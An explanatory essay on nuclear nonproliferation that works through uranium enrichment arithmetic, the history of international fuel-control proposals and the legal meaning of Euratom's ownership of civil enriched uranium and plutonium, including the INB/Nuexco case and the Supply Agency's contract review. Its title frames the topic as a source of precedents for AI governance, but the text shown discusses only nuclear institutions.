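# Euratom's ownership of fissile material, nuclear fuel banks, and what they suggest for controlling dangerous AI

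## Why does control of nuclear weapons turn on who holds enriched uranium and plutonium?

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons use the same two materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. Since the 1940s, governments have looked for ways to let countries run the stations without giving them the means to make the weapons. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has held legal title to civil enriched uranium and plutonium in its member states since 1958, while electricity companies keep the right to use them. Fuel banks hold reactor-grade uranium in reserve for countries whose suppliers cut them off. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently looked to these nuclear institutions for precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons for AI from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear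 material worldwide, and from four other security arrangements.

These nuclear controls focus on enriched uranium and plutonium more than on knowledge or finished bombs, because access to the material limits who can build a weapon. Producing it is the most difficult step, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

### Two routes to weapons material

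A nuclear explosive needs atoms that split when a neutron strikes them and release enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. Uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of it, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. This isotope behaves like the heavier uranium-238 in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. It feeds a gaseous compound, uranium hexafluoride, into centrifuges whose rotors turn 50,000 times a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands of them together in a cascade, where each stage passes enriched gas forward and depleted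 gas back. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Anything below 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU). Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026) that an explosive becomes possible in theory at roughly 20%, though it would need an impractically large mass, and that weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Part of this plutonium splits in the reactor, and the rest stays in the spent fuel, mixed with radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it chemically. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant cannot extract its plutonium. Iran is in that position, which is why Holdren treats uranium as its only current option. He also considers reprocessing more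 demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

### How far reactor fuel is from a bomb

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, that is poorer in it. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of the sorting. It is not a unit of energy, and it does not depend on the technology: only the quantities and concentrations of the streams matter. Wood and colleagues give the formula, whose central term the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

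SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The value function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer, so the formula measures how much better separated the isotopes are when the uranium leaves the plant than when it arrived.

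Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, to make reactor fuel at 4.5%, and the leftover uranium (the tails) is 0.25% uranium-235. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so each kilogram of fuel requires (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg of natural uranium.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.00 | 4.5% | 2.780 | 2.78 |
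| Tails | 8.22 | 0.25% | 5.959 | 48.98 |
| Feed | 9.22 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 44.89 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives 6.87, or about 6.9 SWU. The method is consistent with the industry's own figures, since the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 7.9 SWU for the slightly richer 5% product at the same tails.

Suppose the owner of this fuel wants to enrich it to 90%. Starting from natural uranium, the whole process takes about 208 SWU per kilogram of 90% product. The share of that work already done in making the fuel depends on how much uranium-235 the second stage leaves in its tails. If it leaves the natural concentration of 0.711%, each kilogram at 90% takes 23.6 kg of reactor fuel and a further 46 SWU. Making that much fuel takes 162 SWU, or 78% of the total. If the second stage lowers its tails to 0.25%, the share falls to 70%. Roughly three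 quarters of the work is therefore done while the uranium is still ordinary fuel. Holdren gets 71% for enrichment to 5% and then to 93%, with tails of 0.3% throughout.

Counting atoms explains this result. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4.5% enrichment, 21 remain. Most of the unwanted atoms are therefore removed before the uranium is usable in a weapon, and the plant has far less material to process from then on.

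The same plant can therefore enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 20,000 kg of 5% fuel a year, which takes about 146,000 SWU, or about 2,900 modern centrifuges running continuously. Starting from natural uranium, those centrifuges could produce enough material in a year for about fifteen simple gun-type bombs at 50 kg each, or about thirty of the more efficient implosion type at 25 kg each. If they start from reactor fuel instead, each kilogram at 93% needs only 58 SWU on Holdren's figures, so the plant could in theory finish the first 25 kg in under four days. A year's fuel for one reactor would yield about 1,000 kg in five months.

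Those figures are idealised because they leave out the time needed to convert the plant, though this is short with centrifuges. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which operators can flush in less than an hour. They can feed the low-enriched product back through the existing cascade, and Wood and colleagues estimate that high-enriched uranium begins to appear within days. The older diffusion plants, which forced the gas through porous barriers, separated far less at each stage and needed many more stages. They also drew so much power that they were hard to hide, whereas a centrifuge hall uses about as much electricity per square metre as a restaurant kitchen.

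Iran shows why a stock of enriched uranium matters. According to a leaked 2025 IAEA report, it held 440 kg enriched to 60%. Holdren calculates that Iran had already done about 97% of the work needed to bring that material to weapons grade, and that enriching all of it to 93% would take about 1,500 separative work units (SWU). Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's centrifuges could probably deliver 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. A small surviving fraction of them would be enough if Iran can still reach the uranium, but public evidence doesn't show whether it can.

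### From inspection to ownership

Inspection is the least intrusive way for a government or an international body to try to keep enriched uranium and plutonium out of weapons. The operator keeps its plant and its uranium, and inspectors check the accounts, seals and stocks. They cannot stop a diversion, but they can deter one if they are able to detect it early enough for other governments to react. They have little time to do so if a plant can switch to producing weapons material within days.

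Licensing is more intrusive, because the operator needs permission before it builds a plant or acquires material, and the authority can attach conditions or withdraw the licence. Under a supply monopoly, every lawful purchase goes through one body, which can refuse a sale and knows where all the material has gone. If the authority also owns the material, users hold it on loan, and the authority can set the terms of use and, at least in law, take the material back. The most intrusive arrangement is for the authority to own the plants, which leaves nobody else with a lawful reason to enrich or reprocess.

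Legal ownership does not guarantee physical control, however. If an international body owns uranium in a national reactor, the host state still has physical control of it, and the owner depends on that state's government to honour its claim. The same problem arises when an international body owns the plants, if the host is ready to seize them.

A country that can count on buying fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, even if nobody forbids it from building one.

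### What governments tried

The first scheme for international control of nuclear weapons was also the most thorough. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the problem, and it handed the work to five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist among them. The consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, they concluded unanimously that none would if nations ran their own nuclear industries and were bound only by a promise not to make bombs.

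Their reasons were only partly technical. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so an inspector has to judge intentions. One diffusion plant under national control would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and an agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it was policing. Each inspection would also challenge the good faith of the country inspected. Barnard and colleagues thought rivalry was the underlying problem, because a state that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

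They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous work from nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, and it alone would mine, enrich, make plutonium and study atomic explosives. This was feasible because uranium is the only substance found in nature in quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich ores occur in few places. Governments and companies could still do other research, use nuclear materials in medicine and run the safer reactors, but they would need a licence and would have to lease their fuel from the Authority. The lease would give the Authority's inspectors a right of entry.

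The plan's main advantage was that it made violations easy to recognize. Under inspection alone, a uranium mine is lawful, and inspectors must determine what happens to the ore. Once only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, whatever its owner intends. The same is true of an enrichment plant. Barnard and colleagues did not claim that this would prevent a nation from seizing the plants and stockpiles on its soil. They wanted these spread among nations so that none would gain a decisive lead by doing so.

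The leased fuel was a weaker point of the plan. It was to be "denatured", or mixed with an additive that made it useless for explosives until removed. Removal would require a large and skilled effort, and was expected to take two or three years for the fuel of one power reactor. Doubts arose as soon as the plan became public on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, as the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records, General Leslie Groves had called together leading scientists of the bomb project to consider how much safety the method gave. The obvious additive for uranium is uranium-238, which makes LEU a form of denatured uranium. LEU now gives less protection against a state with its own enrichment plant, because centrifuges have made enrichment easier and much of the separative work (SWU) needed for weapons-grade uranium has already been done in making LEU.

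President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before introducing controls. It had grounds for suspicion, because the covering letter to the American report left open how long the United States would go on making bombs. Washington would not give up its monopoly in return for only a promise. The talks failed, and no state has ever been subject to the full scheme, so whether it would give a clear alarm remains untested.

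The United States did adopt public ownership at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. Congress kept that rule when it opened the industry to private companies in 1954, and firms that built reactors leased the fuel from the government. The arrangement ended on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said the new law would allow private ownership of nuclear fuel in the country for the first time, and he presented the change as a response to progress in nuclear power. Private ownership of power-reactor fuel was to become compulsory from the middle of 1973.

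Congress deleted its earlier finding that federal ownership was essential to the common defence, but another clause, reproduced on the legal site CustomsMobile, left the government's powers of control and regulation unaffected. Lawmakers had evidently come to think that licensing could provide enough protection without federal ownership. This is some evidence against the need for public ownership, but the case was an easy one because a single government had courts and police with authority over every owner, and it already had nuclear weapons. An international body has no such courts or police.

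President Eisenhower revived the idea of international control in a more modest form in December 1953. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stocks to a store run by a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and release it for medicine, farming and electricity. Each contribution would slightly reduce military stocks, and countries without a nuclear industry would gain access to one. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but the large store never came about. Suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the IAEA became mainly an inspectorate. It reports suspected violations to its board of 35 states, which can refer them to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues stress that the IAEA has no authority to take action itself.

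The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave those inspections their present scope. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced such weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion. In return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it. It does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may build a plant that could supply a bomb programme, provided it declares the plant, admits the inspectors and makes no bomb. This is close to the arrangement Lilienthal's board rejected in 1946.

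This is why interest later grew in assured fuel supply. A state with reactors can argue that it needs its own enrichment plant in case foreign suppliers fail it, and Wood and colleagues take the argument seriously. Enrichment is a small part of the price of electricity, so even a national plant that enriched at three times the market rate would raise the cost of nuclear power by less than 10%. A government may regard that as cheap insurance. To the usual objection that the fuel market has never failed, Wood and colleagues answer that it has mostly served friends and that no state has yet been seen supplying fuel to its enemy. A guarantee from a neutral body would address that worry, but not two other motives they describe: the prestige of mastering the centrifuge, and resentment of a treaty under which some states keep their weapons while others are asked to give up one more right.

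## What does it mean that Euratom owns the material?

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957 and gave the new Community legal title to their civil enriched uranium and plutonium. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also called for an international authority to own the fuel, which it would have leased out. Euratom's users have much more freedom than they would under a lease. They pay the Community no rent, may burn the material without limit and keep the profit if its price rises. The Community keeps only a few rights, which matter mainly when something goes wrong, and lawyers have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether to call this ownership.

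### The bargain between France and West Germany

During the negotiations of 1955 to 1957, France wanted Euratom to own all fissile material and to be its only supplier. French negotiators argued that a monopoly would give every user access without discrimination and allow effective control over how the material was used. Without such control, the United States would refuse to cooperate or insist on its own controls. France also hoped that Euratom would have as much influence in nuclear affairs as the United States and the Soviet Union.

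France's main aims were more national, according to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, a short history from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. France wanted to prevent West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get enough cheap material for its own plants, which were already well advanced.

France's conduct at the talks supports that reading. On 13 and 14 December 1956 its delegation asked for preferential supplies for ten years, although it had defended the monopoly as a guarantee of equal access. The other delegations objected, especially West Germany, which wanted to build up its own industry. France replied that ownership and the monopoly were non-negotiable, but it offered exceptions to the monopoly. A member state could buy from outside the Community if Euratom supplied too little, charged too much or offered terms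 that differed from those on the world market.

These concessions concerned supply and did not settle the dispute over ownership. On 1 February 1957 the conference secretariat analysed the conditions for ownership in a paper now available as CVCE's *Memorandum on the ownership of fissile material in Euratom* (1957). The archive of the Council of the European Union keeps it in a file mainly about military uses of nuclear energy. In Paris on 19 and 20 February, the heads of government and foreign ministers agreed that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials.

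The word "special" greatly narrowed the French proposal. Vassanelli (1969), in *Euratom*, a legal study of the Community's powers, quotes the definition in Article 197 of the Treaty. Special fissile materials are plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233, and anything that contains them. The Council, where the member governments vote, can add others by a qualified majority, but it cannot add what the Treaty calls source materials, so the Community did not own uranium ore, natural uranium or thorium. It did not own the reactors, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants either. Under Article 91, national law decides who owns everything that the Community does not.

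A German company could thus own a mine, the uranium from it and the plant that enriched it, but the Community would own the enriched uranium. This gave France common ownership of the materials closest to a weapon and allowed West Germany to have a private nuclear industry. However, the Euratom Treaty also allows national enrichment plants. It left out international ownership of the dangerous plants, which was the part of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan that made violations easy to recognise.

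The six governments could have kept title for themselves or left it with the users. Vassanelli thinks either choice would have favoured the countries that already had nuclear material, and the others would have developed their industries more slowly or not at all. National ownership might also have encouraged governments to put their own industries first. He adds that the United States and other nuclear powers were likely to share material and knowledge more readily with an organised group than with individual European countries. These reasons mostly concern fair access. They involve keeping the material away from bomb-makers only indirectly, because foreign suppliers would want assurances about that before they sold.

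### Who owns and who uses

Article 86 of the current treaty text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. The right covers all such material that a member state, person or company produces or imports, provided it is subject to Euratom safeguards.

As Vassanelli points out, Euratom gains title when the material is produced or imported, whether or not it knows the material exists. Nobody has to sign a transfer. Euratom would therefore own a secret stock of civil plutonium even without knowing where the plutonium was.

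The reference to safeguards also limits what the Community owns. Euratom's inspections do not extend to material that a member state has assigned to defence, so the Community does not own that material. Mathijsen, a legal adviser at Euratom writing in a personal capacity, made this point in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* (1961). He concluded that the Community's property rights end where its power to control ends.

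Article 87 then gives most of the usual benefits of ownership to the holders, who have an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of material that has "properly come into their possession". Consumption is the stronger of the two rights, because it lets a utility use up the Community's uranium in a reactor without owing the Community anything for it.

The right of use has conditions. The holder must have come into possession of the material "properly", so a thief or smuggler gains no right to use it. The holder must also comply with safeguards and with health and safety rules, and respect the Euratom Supply Agency's right of option. The Agency is the Community body that concludes supply contracts, and the right of option lets it buy material produced in the Community before anyone else. Within those limits, the utility decides which reactor the fuel goes into and how long it stays there.

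Article 57 of the consolidated Treaty also separates title from use. It gives the Agency an option to acquire ownership of natural uranium, but only the rights to use and consume enriched uranium or plutonium, because the Community already has title to them. The Agency therefore has to pay to use material that belongs to the Community of which it is a part.

### The account that keeps the Community neutral

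When the Community becomes the owner of fuel that a utility has paid for, the Treaty needs rules on who is owed what. Article 88 requires the Supply Agency to keep a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account in the Community's name, and Article 89 specifies the entries.

Suppose a utility imports a batch of enriched uranium and pays the foreign seller €60 million (an invented figure). The Community becomes the owner when the batch arrives. In the account, the utility is credited with €60 million for the property the Community has gained, and debited the same amount because the utility keeps the batch. The entries cancel out, so no money passes between the Community and the utility.

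If the utility returns the batch to the Community, Article 89 requires an entry for the material's value, similar to the one for an import.

| Event | Credit to the utility (€ million) | Debit to the utility (€ million) | The Community then owes the utility (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch arrives and title passes | 60 | – | 60 |
| The utility keeps the batch | – | 60 | 0 |
| It returns the batch after the price has risen | 75 | – | 75 |
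| Or it returns the batch after the price has fallen | 45 | – | 45 |

The utility has made €15 million in the first case and lost €15 million in the second. The Community breaks even both times, because it receives uranium worth exactly what it owes. Article 89 requires that changes in value bring the Community neither loss nor gain, so the holder takes both. By contrast, an ordinary owner who lends out a gold bar still profits when the price of gold goes up.

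The same rule covers fuel that the utility burns. The fuel loses nearly all its value in the reactor, but the Community owes the utility nothing for the €60 million it spent, because the account already stands at zero. The fuel also produces some plutonium, which becomes Community property too. The plutonium's value is entered as both a credit and a debit, which cancel out for as long as the utility keeps it. If storing the plutonium costs more than any buyer would pay for it, the utility bears that loss as well.

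Because the Community does not carry the price risk on the civil enriched uranium in its member states, it does not need a large budget to cover a fall in the market. But it also has no financial reason to care what happens to its property.

The account would have more effect if the Community supplied material from its own stock. A utility that received such a batch would be debited without the matching credit, and would owe the full €60 million. Under Article 89, any balance is payable as soon as the creditor asks for it. When the Agency trades on its own behalf, it is treated under the Treaty like any other company, and its account is debited and credited in the same way.

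It is unclear whether the Agency has ever run the account. Vassanelli wrote in 1969 of special financial accounts "used in business transactions", but he cited a commentary on the Treaty published in 1958, two years before the Agency started work, so it could not have described the Agency's practice. Prieto Serrano's study of attempts to reform the Treaty, *Wakening the serpent* (2006), lists among the arguments for change that the chapters on supply and ownership contain provisions that have fallen into disuse or have never been used. She does not say which description fits the account. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) on EUR-Lex, the official legal database, is still marked as having Article 88 in force, which shows only that nobody has repealed it. For fuel that utilities buy for themselves, the entries would cancel out,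 so the account could be ignored for decades without anyone losing money.

### What the owner can still do

Mathijsen asked what the Community's ownership could still mean when the holder has the use, value and risk of the material. His most important answer was that holders cannot sell or otherwise dispose of the material as if they owned it. Utilities do trade enriched uranium, but they pass on only the right to use and consume it, under contracts that go through the Supply Agency. If someone transferred the material out of the Community without authorisation, Euratom, as its owner, could demand it back.

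He also noted that Community property is protected against seizure. Under the protocol on the Community's privileges and immunities, no court or public authority may take coercive measures against that property unless the Court of Justice authorises them. If a utility went bankrupt, its creditors could not seize the fuel without this authorisation.

It is easier to judge how much ownership adds to Euratom's other powers by looking at natural uranium, which the Community does not own. Euratom inspects natural uranium, and the Supply Agency has a right of option over it. According to Mathijsen, the Commission, the Community's executive, can withdraw all of a company's natural uranium if the company breaks the safeguards rules. It can do the same with enriched uranium. The power to confiscate therefore comes from the safeguards chapter, and Euratom would keep it if the member states abolished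 Community ownership under Article 86.

Ownership makes a difference mainly outside the Community's territory and against outsiders. A licence or inspection rule has no force once the material reaches a country that does not recognise it, but an owner can ask that country's courts to return its property. The courts might not accept a title that carries so few of an owner's normal powers, and Mathijsen cited no case in which Euratom had tried this.

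Mathijsen had a practical reason to prefer a modest reading of the Community's title. In 1961 the American government still owned all nuclear fuel in the United States, and European users found it cheaper to lease from abroad than to buy. Some lawyers had at first thought that Article 86 made leasing impossible, because the Community could not become the owner of material that belonged to a foreign lessor and would therefore have to buy everything. Mathijsen avoided this result by calling the Community's title essentially "administrative", so that it could exist alongside someone else's ordinary ownership of the same uranium. This solved the problem with leases, but it meant conceding that the Community's ownership does not exclude other owners, as ownership normally would.

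### Alarm in the House of Commons

In November 1978 a dispute about treaty-making drew British politicians' attention to the Community's ownership of fissile material. The IAEA was drafting a convention on physical protection, which means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage in plants and during transport. On 14 November the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could join the convention only if the Community did too (Ruling 1/78, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection*, 1978).

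A convention on guarding nuclear material concerns property that belongs to the Community. Some members of Parliament saw the ruling as a threat to British control. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, David Stoddart said that it had serious implications for the ownership of Britain's nuclear supplies. Frank Hooley feared that responsibility for policing nuclear installations would move to Brussels. The Energy Secretary, Tony Benn, shared some of this anxiety. He worried that the Treaty could be read to mean that "the Euratom Agency" owned all special fissile materials, which he said would have very serious consequences.

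Article 86 had said almost exactly that since 1958, except that it names the Community, not the Agency, as the owner. Britain accepted the article when it joined in 1973. More than five years later, the minister responsible for nuclear energy still treated Community ownership as a worrying possibility, so it can have had little effect on how Britain ran its reactors.

The government's written answers were calmer. In December, a Foreign Office minister explained that the ruling concerned a future convention in a field that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not cover (Hansard, 1978). In January, Benn said that Britain had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material on its territory, and that the Community would have to be associated with the member states in accepting the convention (Hansard, 1979). The Community's exact role was still undecided. After the change of government that spring,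 Stoddart asked again about the ownership and movement of fissile material. The new Energy Secretary, David Howell, replied that the issues were complex and that ministers were still studying them (Hansard, 1979). These answers describe the Community as having a part in negotiating the convention, but nothing in them suggests that Britain had to give up control of any material.

### A Brazilian claim to Community property

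The Court's best opportunity to explain Article 86 came from a bankruptcy. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which obtains fuel for Brazil's nuclear power stations, had a long-standing contract with the European enrichment company Urenco, which delivered enriched uranium to it in 1984. INB paid Siemens to store the uranium in Germany, first at Hanau and later at Lingen.

In 1993 INB decided to earn money from the stock. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a Swiss trader, Nuexco Exchange, would pass uranium to American power stations. The buyer would become the owner, return a similar quantity later and pay INB a royalty in the meantime. Nuexco had already given the Swiss bank UBS a potential claim on all its goods and the revenue from them. Its American arm in Denver had also made a supply-and-return agreement with Texas Utilities Electric, which ran a nuclear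 power station.

The Denver company went bankrupt in 1995, and bankruptcy proceedings against the Swiss company began a little over a year later. INB, UBS and Texas Utilities then all claimed to own uranium that had passed through Nuexco. A court in Osnabrück ruled against INB. On appeal, INB in effect relied on the Community's title to undo its own sale. It argued that the uranium had been under Euratom's rules because Urenco had enriched it in the Community, and that ownership had therefore never passed to the Swiss or the Americans.

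The appeal court in Oldenburg referred eleven questions to the Court of Justice, two of which are central. *Дело C-123/04* (2006), on the Bulgarian case-law database eu.caselaw.bg, reproduces them. The judges asked whether enrichment counts as "production" under Article 86, in which case all uranium enriched in the Community would become the Community's property. They also asked whether anyone can acquire ordinary ownership under the German Civil Code of material that already belongs to the Community, and whether the right of use in Article 87 is itself a kind of property right alongside the ordinary ones. Paragraph 903 of the Code lets an owner deal with a thing as he pleases and exclude others from it, within the limits of the law and other people's rights. Neither the Community nor a utility fits that description well, because the Community cannot use its uranium as it pleases and the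 utility cannot sell it as it pleases.

The Court left these questions open in its judgment of 12 September 2006. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) reprints the Court's five answers, none of which deals with Article 86 or 87. The Court held that enrichment counts as "processing" under the supply chapter. It also held that a foreign company does not become subject to Euratom's rules for Community companies merely because it has uranium enriched or stored in the Community, or buys and sells uranium stored there. Foreign companies also did not need the Commission's consent for contracts among themselves about such uranium.

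These answers were probably enough to defeat INB's argument. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company had claimed that the uranium stayed under Community control because nobody had asked permission to export it, but the Court found that no permission was needed. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, had reached the same conclusion in April. The Commission also took part, but Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered by* (2006) reports that its argument was about supply contracts. It said that all enrichment contracts should go through the Supply Agency.

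One of the five answers does bear on ownership. The Court accepted that an enrichment company need not return the same uranium that a customer delivered, so long as the quantity and quality match. It accepted this even where the company becomes the owner of the raw material and must later transfer title to the enriched uranium to the customer. This implies that companies can pass on some kind of title to enriched uranium. That fits Mathijsen's idea that private ownership can exist alongside the Community's, although the Court did not adopt it. The answer also shows how difficult it would be to claim back a particular batch. Enrichment plants treat uranium of the same quality as interchangeable, and once one batch has replaced another, an owner has to show which one is its property.

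### Fiction, trust or reserve power

The most dismissive view of the Community's title, and one of the oldest, comes from Bohm, an American legal scholar whom Vassanelli quotes. He wrote in 1962 that the title is "devoid of all legal characteristics of the traditional institution of ownership". In his view there is no such thing as supranational ownership, and one can understand the Community's right only by relating it to the national law of the member states. The financial account supports his view, since an owner who can neither gain nor lose has no economic interest in the thing owned. The German judges' questions also support it, because more than forty years later the judges still could not tell how the Community's title fitted into their civil code.

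If the protection from creditors and the right to reclaim exported material are real, Euratom's title is more than a fiction and is better compared to a trustee's. In English law, a trustee holds the legal title to property while the beneficiaries enjoy its use and value, and the trustee's task is to see that nobody takes unfair advantage. Vassanelli describes a similar purpose for common ownership, which was meant to keep countries without nuclear material from falling behind those that had it. A trustee, however, has to manage the property actively for the beneficiaries, while the property chapter gives the Community only the account to manage.

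The Community's title can also be seen as a reserve power, which it rarely needs but could use if its other controls failed. The clearest case is Mathijsen's example of material that leaves the Community without permission. Article 2 of the consolidated Treaty gives this view some support, because it lists exercising the right of ownership among the Community's tasks. But the view lacks support in practice. In the Brazilian dispute over uranium enriched in the Community, the party that invoked the Community's ownership was a foreign company with its own interest in the outcome.

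Mathijsen gave a political explanation for Euratom's ownership. When the six governments drafted the Treaty, private ownership of nuclear material seemed unacceptable, and in other countries the state owned it. Common ownership met the expectation of public ownership while leaving companies free to run the industry. The United States abandoned public ownership in 1964, but the Euratom Treaty still provides for it.

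Article 90 would make such a change fairly simple in principle. When new circumstances require it, a member state or the Commission can ask to adjust the ownership rules. The Council can then decide on a proposal from the Commission after consulting the European Parliament. No treaty conference is necessary, but the Council must be unanimous. Vassanelli advised against any change in the near future. He thought the members could perhaps renegotiate the Treaty to give ownership to their governments, but only once Community inspections worked and every state felt sure it could enjoy the benefits of nuclear energy without owning the material.

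Prieto Serrano found that, as of 2006, nobody had used the procedure. Broader attempts at reform had also failed. In 1996 Ireland proposed revising the Treaty, with support from Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden, but the proposal had stalled by the following year. In 2003 the body drafting a constitution for Europe declined to change the Treaty's substance. An unofficial draft, written at the request of the Commission's president, would have removed the articles no longer in use, but the drafting body did not support it.

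Prieto Serrano's explanation is that governments avoid reopening nuclear questions while the public is divided, and that the Treaty leaves them enough freedom for them to tolerate it. She also thinks some of the unused articles might still prove useful. The survival of Article 86 is weak evidence that governments value it as a reserve power, because keeping it hardly burdens them and removing it would require all of them to agree.

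## Who decides what nuclear fuel a European utility may buy?

The Community's legal title to enriched uranium has had little effect on how utilities run their reactors. Its control over purchases affects them more directly, because a contract to supply nuclear material is generally void without the agreement of the Euratom Supply Agency. The founding governments designed the Agency to act as an intermediary between every producer and user in the Community, but since 1960 utilities have negotiated most of their purchases themselves and the Agency has reviewed the contracts. It can still refuse a contract or attach a condition, and three disputes between 1971 and 1999 established the limits of that power.

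### The market the Treaty planned

Articles 52 to 76 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* set out a common supply policy based on equal access to sources of supply. Article 52 bans practices designed to give some users a privileged position. It also gives the Agency a right of option on material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material comes from. Both rights cover ores and natural uranium.

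The Agency has its own legal personality and finances, but the Commission appoints its director, gives it directives and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to how the Agency has used either right can appeal to the Commission, which has a month to decide.

Under Article 60, users would regularly tell the Agency how much material they needed, of what kind and origin, for what purpose and at what price. Producers would tell it what they could offer. The Agency would inform all users of the offers and the total demand, set a deadline for orders and announce the terms on which it could meet them. Supply and demand would determine the price. If there was too little material, the Agency would divide it in proportion to the orders. For example, if a mine offered 600 tonnes of uranium and three utilities ordered 400, 300 and 100 tonnes, or 800 in total, each would receive 75% of its order,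 which is 300, 225 and 75 tonnes.

The Agency must fill every order unless "legal or material obstacles" prevent it. It may not treat users differently because of what they plan to do with the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. The supply chapter therefore does little by itself to keep material away from bomb-makers. It relies on other laws, safeguards and foreign suppliers' conditions for that.

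### Exceptions for shortage, producers and enrichment

Under Article 66, if the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessively high prices, users can ask the Commission for the right to buy directly from outside the Community. The right lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it. The Commission can also object to a particular contract within a month. This exception was one of the concessions France offered in 1956 to win support for the monopoly.

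Article 62 makes a separate exception for producers of enriched uranium and plutonium. They keep possession of the material and may use as much of it as they need, store it with the Agency's permission, or pass it to companies with which they have a direct connection. A country with enrichment or reprocessing plants can therefore supply part of its own industry without offering the material to everyone else.

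Article 75 covers processing, and the Court of Justice held in the Brazilian dispute that this includes enrichment. If a utility buys natural uranium, pays another company to enrich it and then gets the material back, the supply chapter does not apply to the enrichment contract. The parties only have to notify the Agency of the contract and the quantities. The Commission can stop a company from sending uranium abroad for processing if it thinks the work would be unsafe or inefficient or would lose material. When a foreign customer has uranium processed in the Community and then takes it out, the Community does not become the owner, although safeguards apply while the uranium is there.

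As a result, the Agency has more say over the purchase of natural uranium than over its enrichment, which brings it closer to weapons grade. Inspectors have to monitor the enrichment plants.

### How the Agency became a reviewer

The Treaty's drafters expected uranium to be scarce, and a single buyer would have made it easier to share. By the time the Agency opened on 1 June 1960, uranium was abundant. According to the pleadings in the European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971), the Agency adapted through its rules of 5 May 1960, which introduced a "simplified procedure" for natural uranium and thorium. This let a utility choose a supplier and negotiate with it directly. The parties had to follow the Agency's general conditions and submit the contract to the Agency. If the Agency raised no objection within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract.

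The Agency revised these rules in 1975. By the early 1990s, the utility and the supplier first agreed on the quantity, price and delivery dates, then sent the contract to the Agency. The Agency had ten working days to sign it, refuse it or sign it with a condition. A party that disagreed had fifteen days to take the decision to the Commission, and could go to court if the Commission rejected its complaint or failed to answer. According to the Agency, new rules replaced the amended 1960 rules in 2021.

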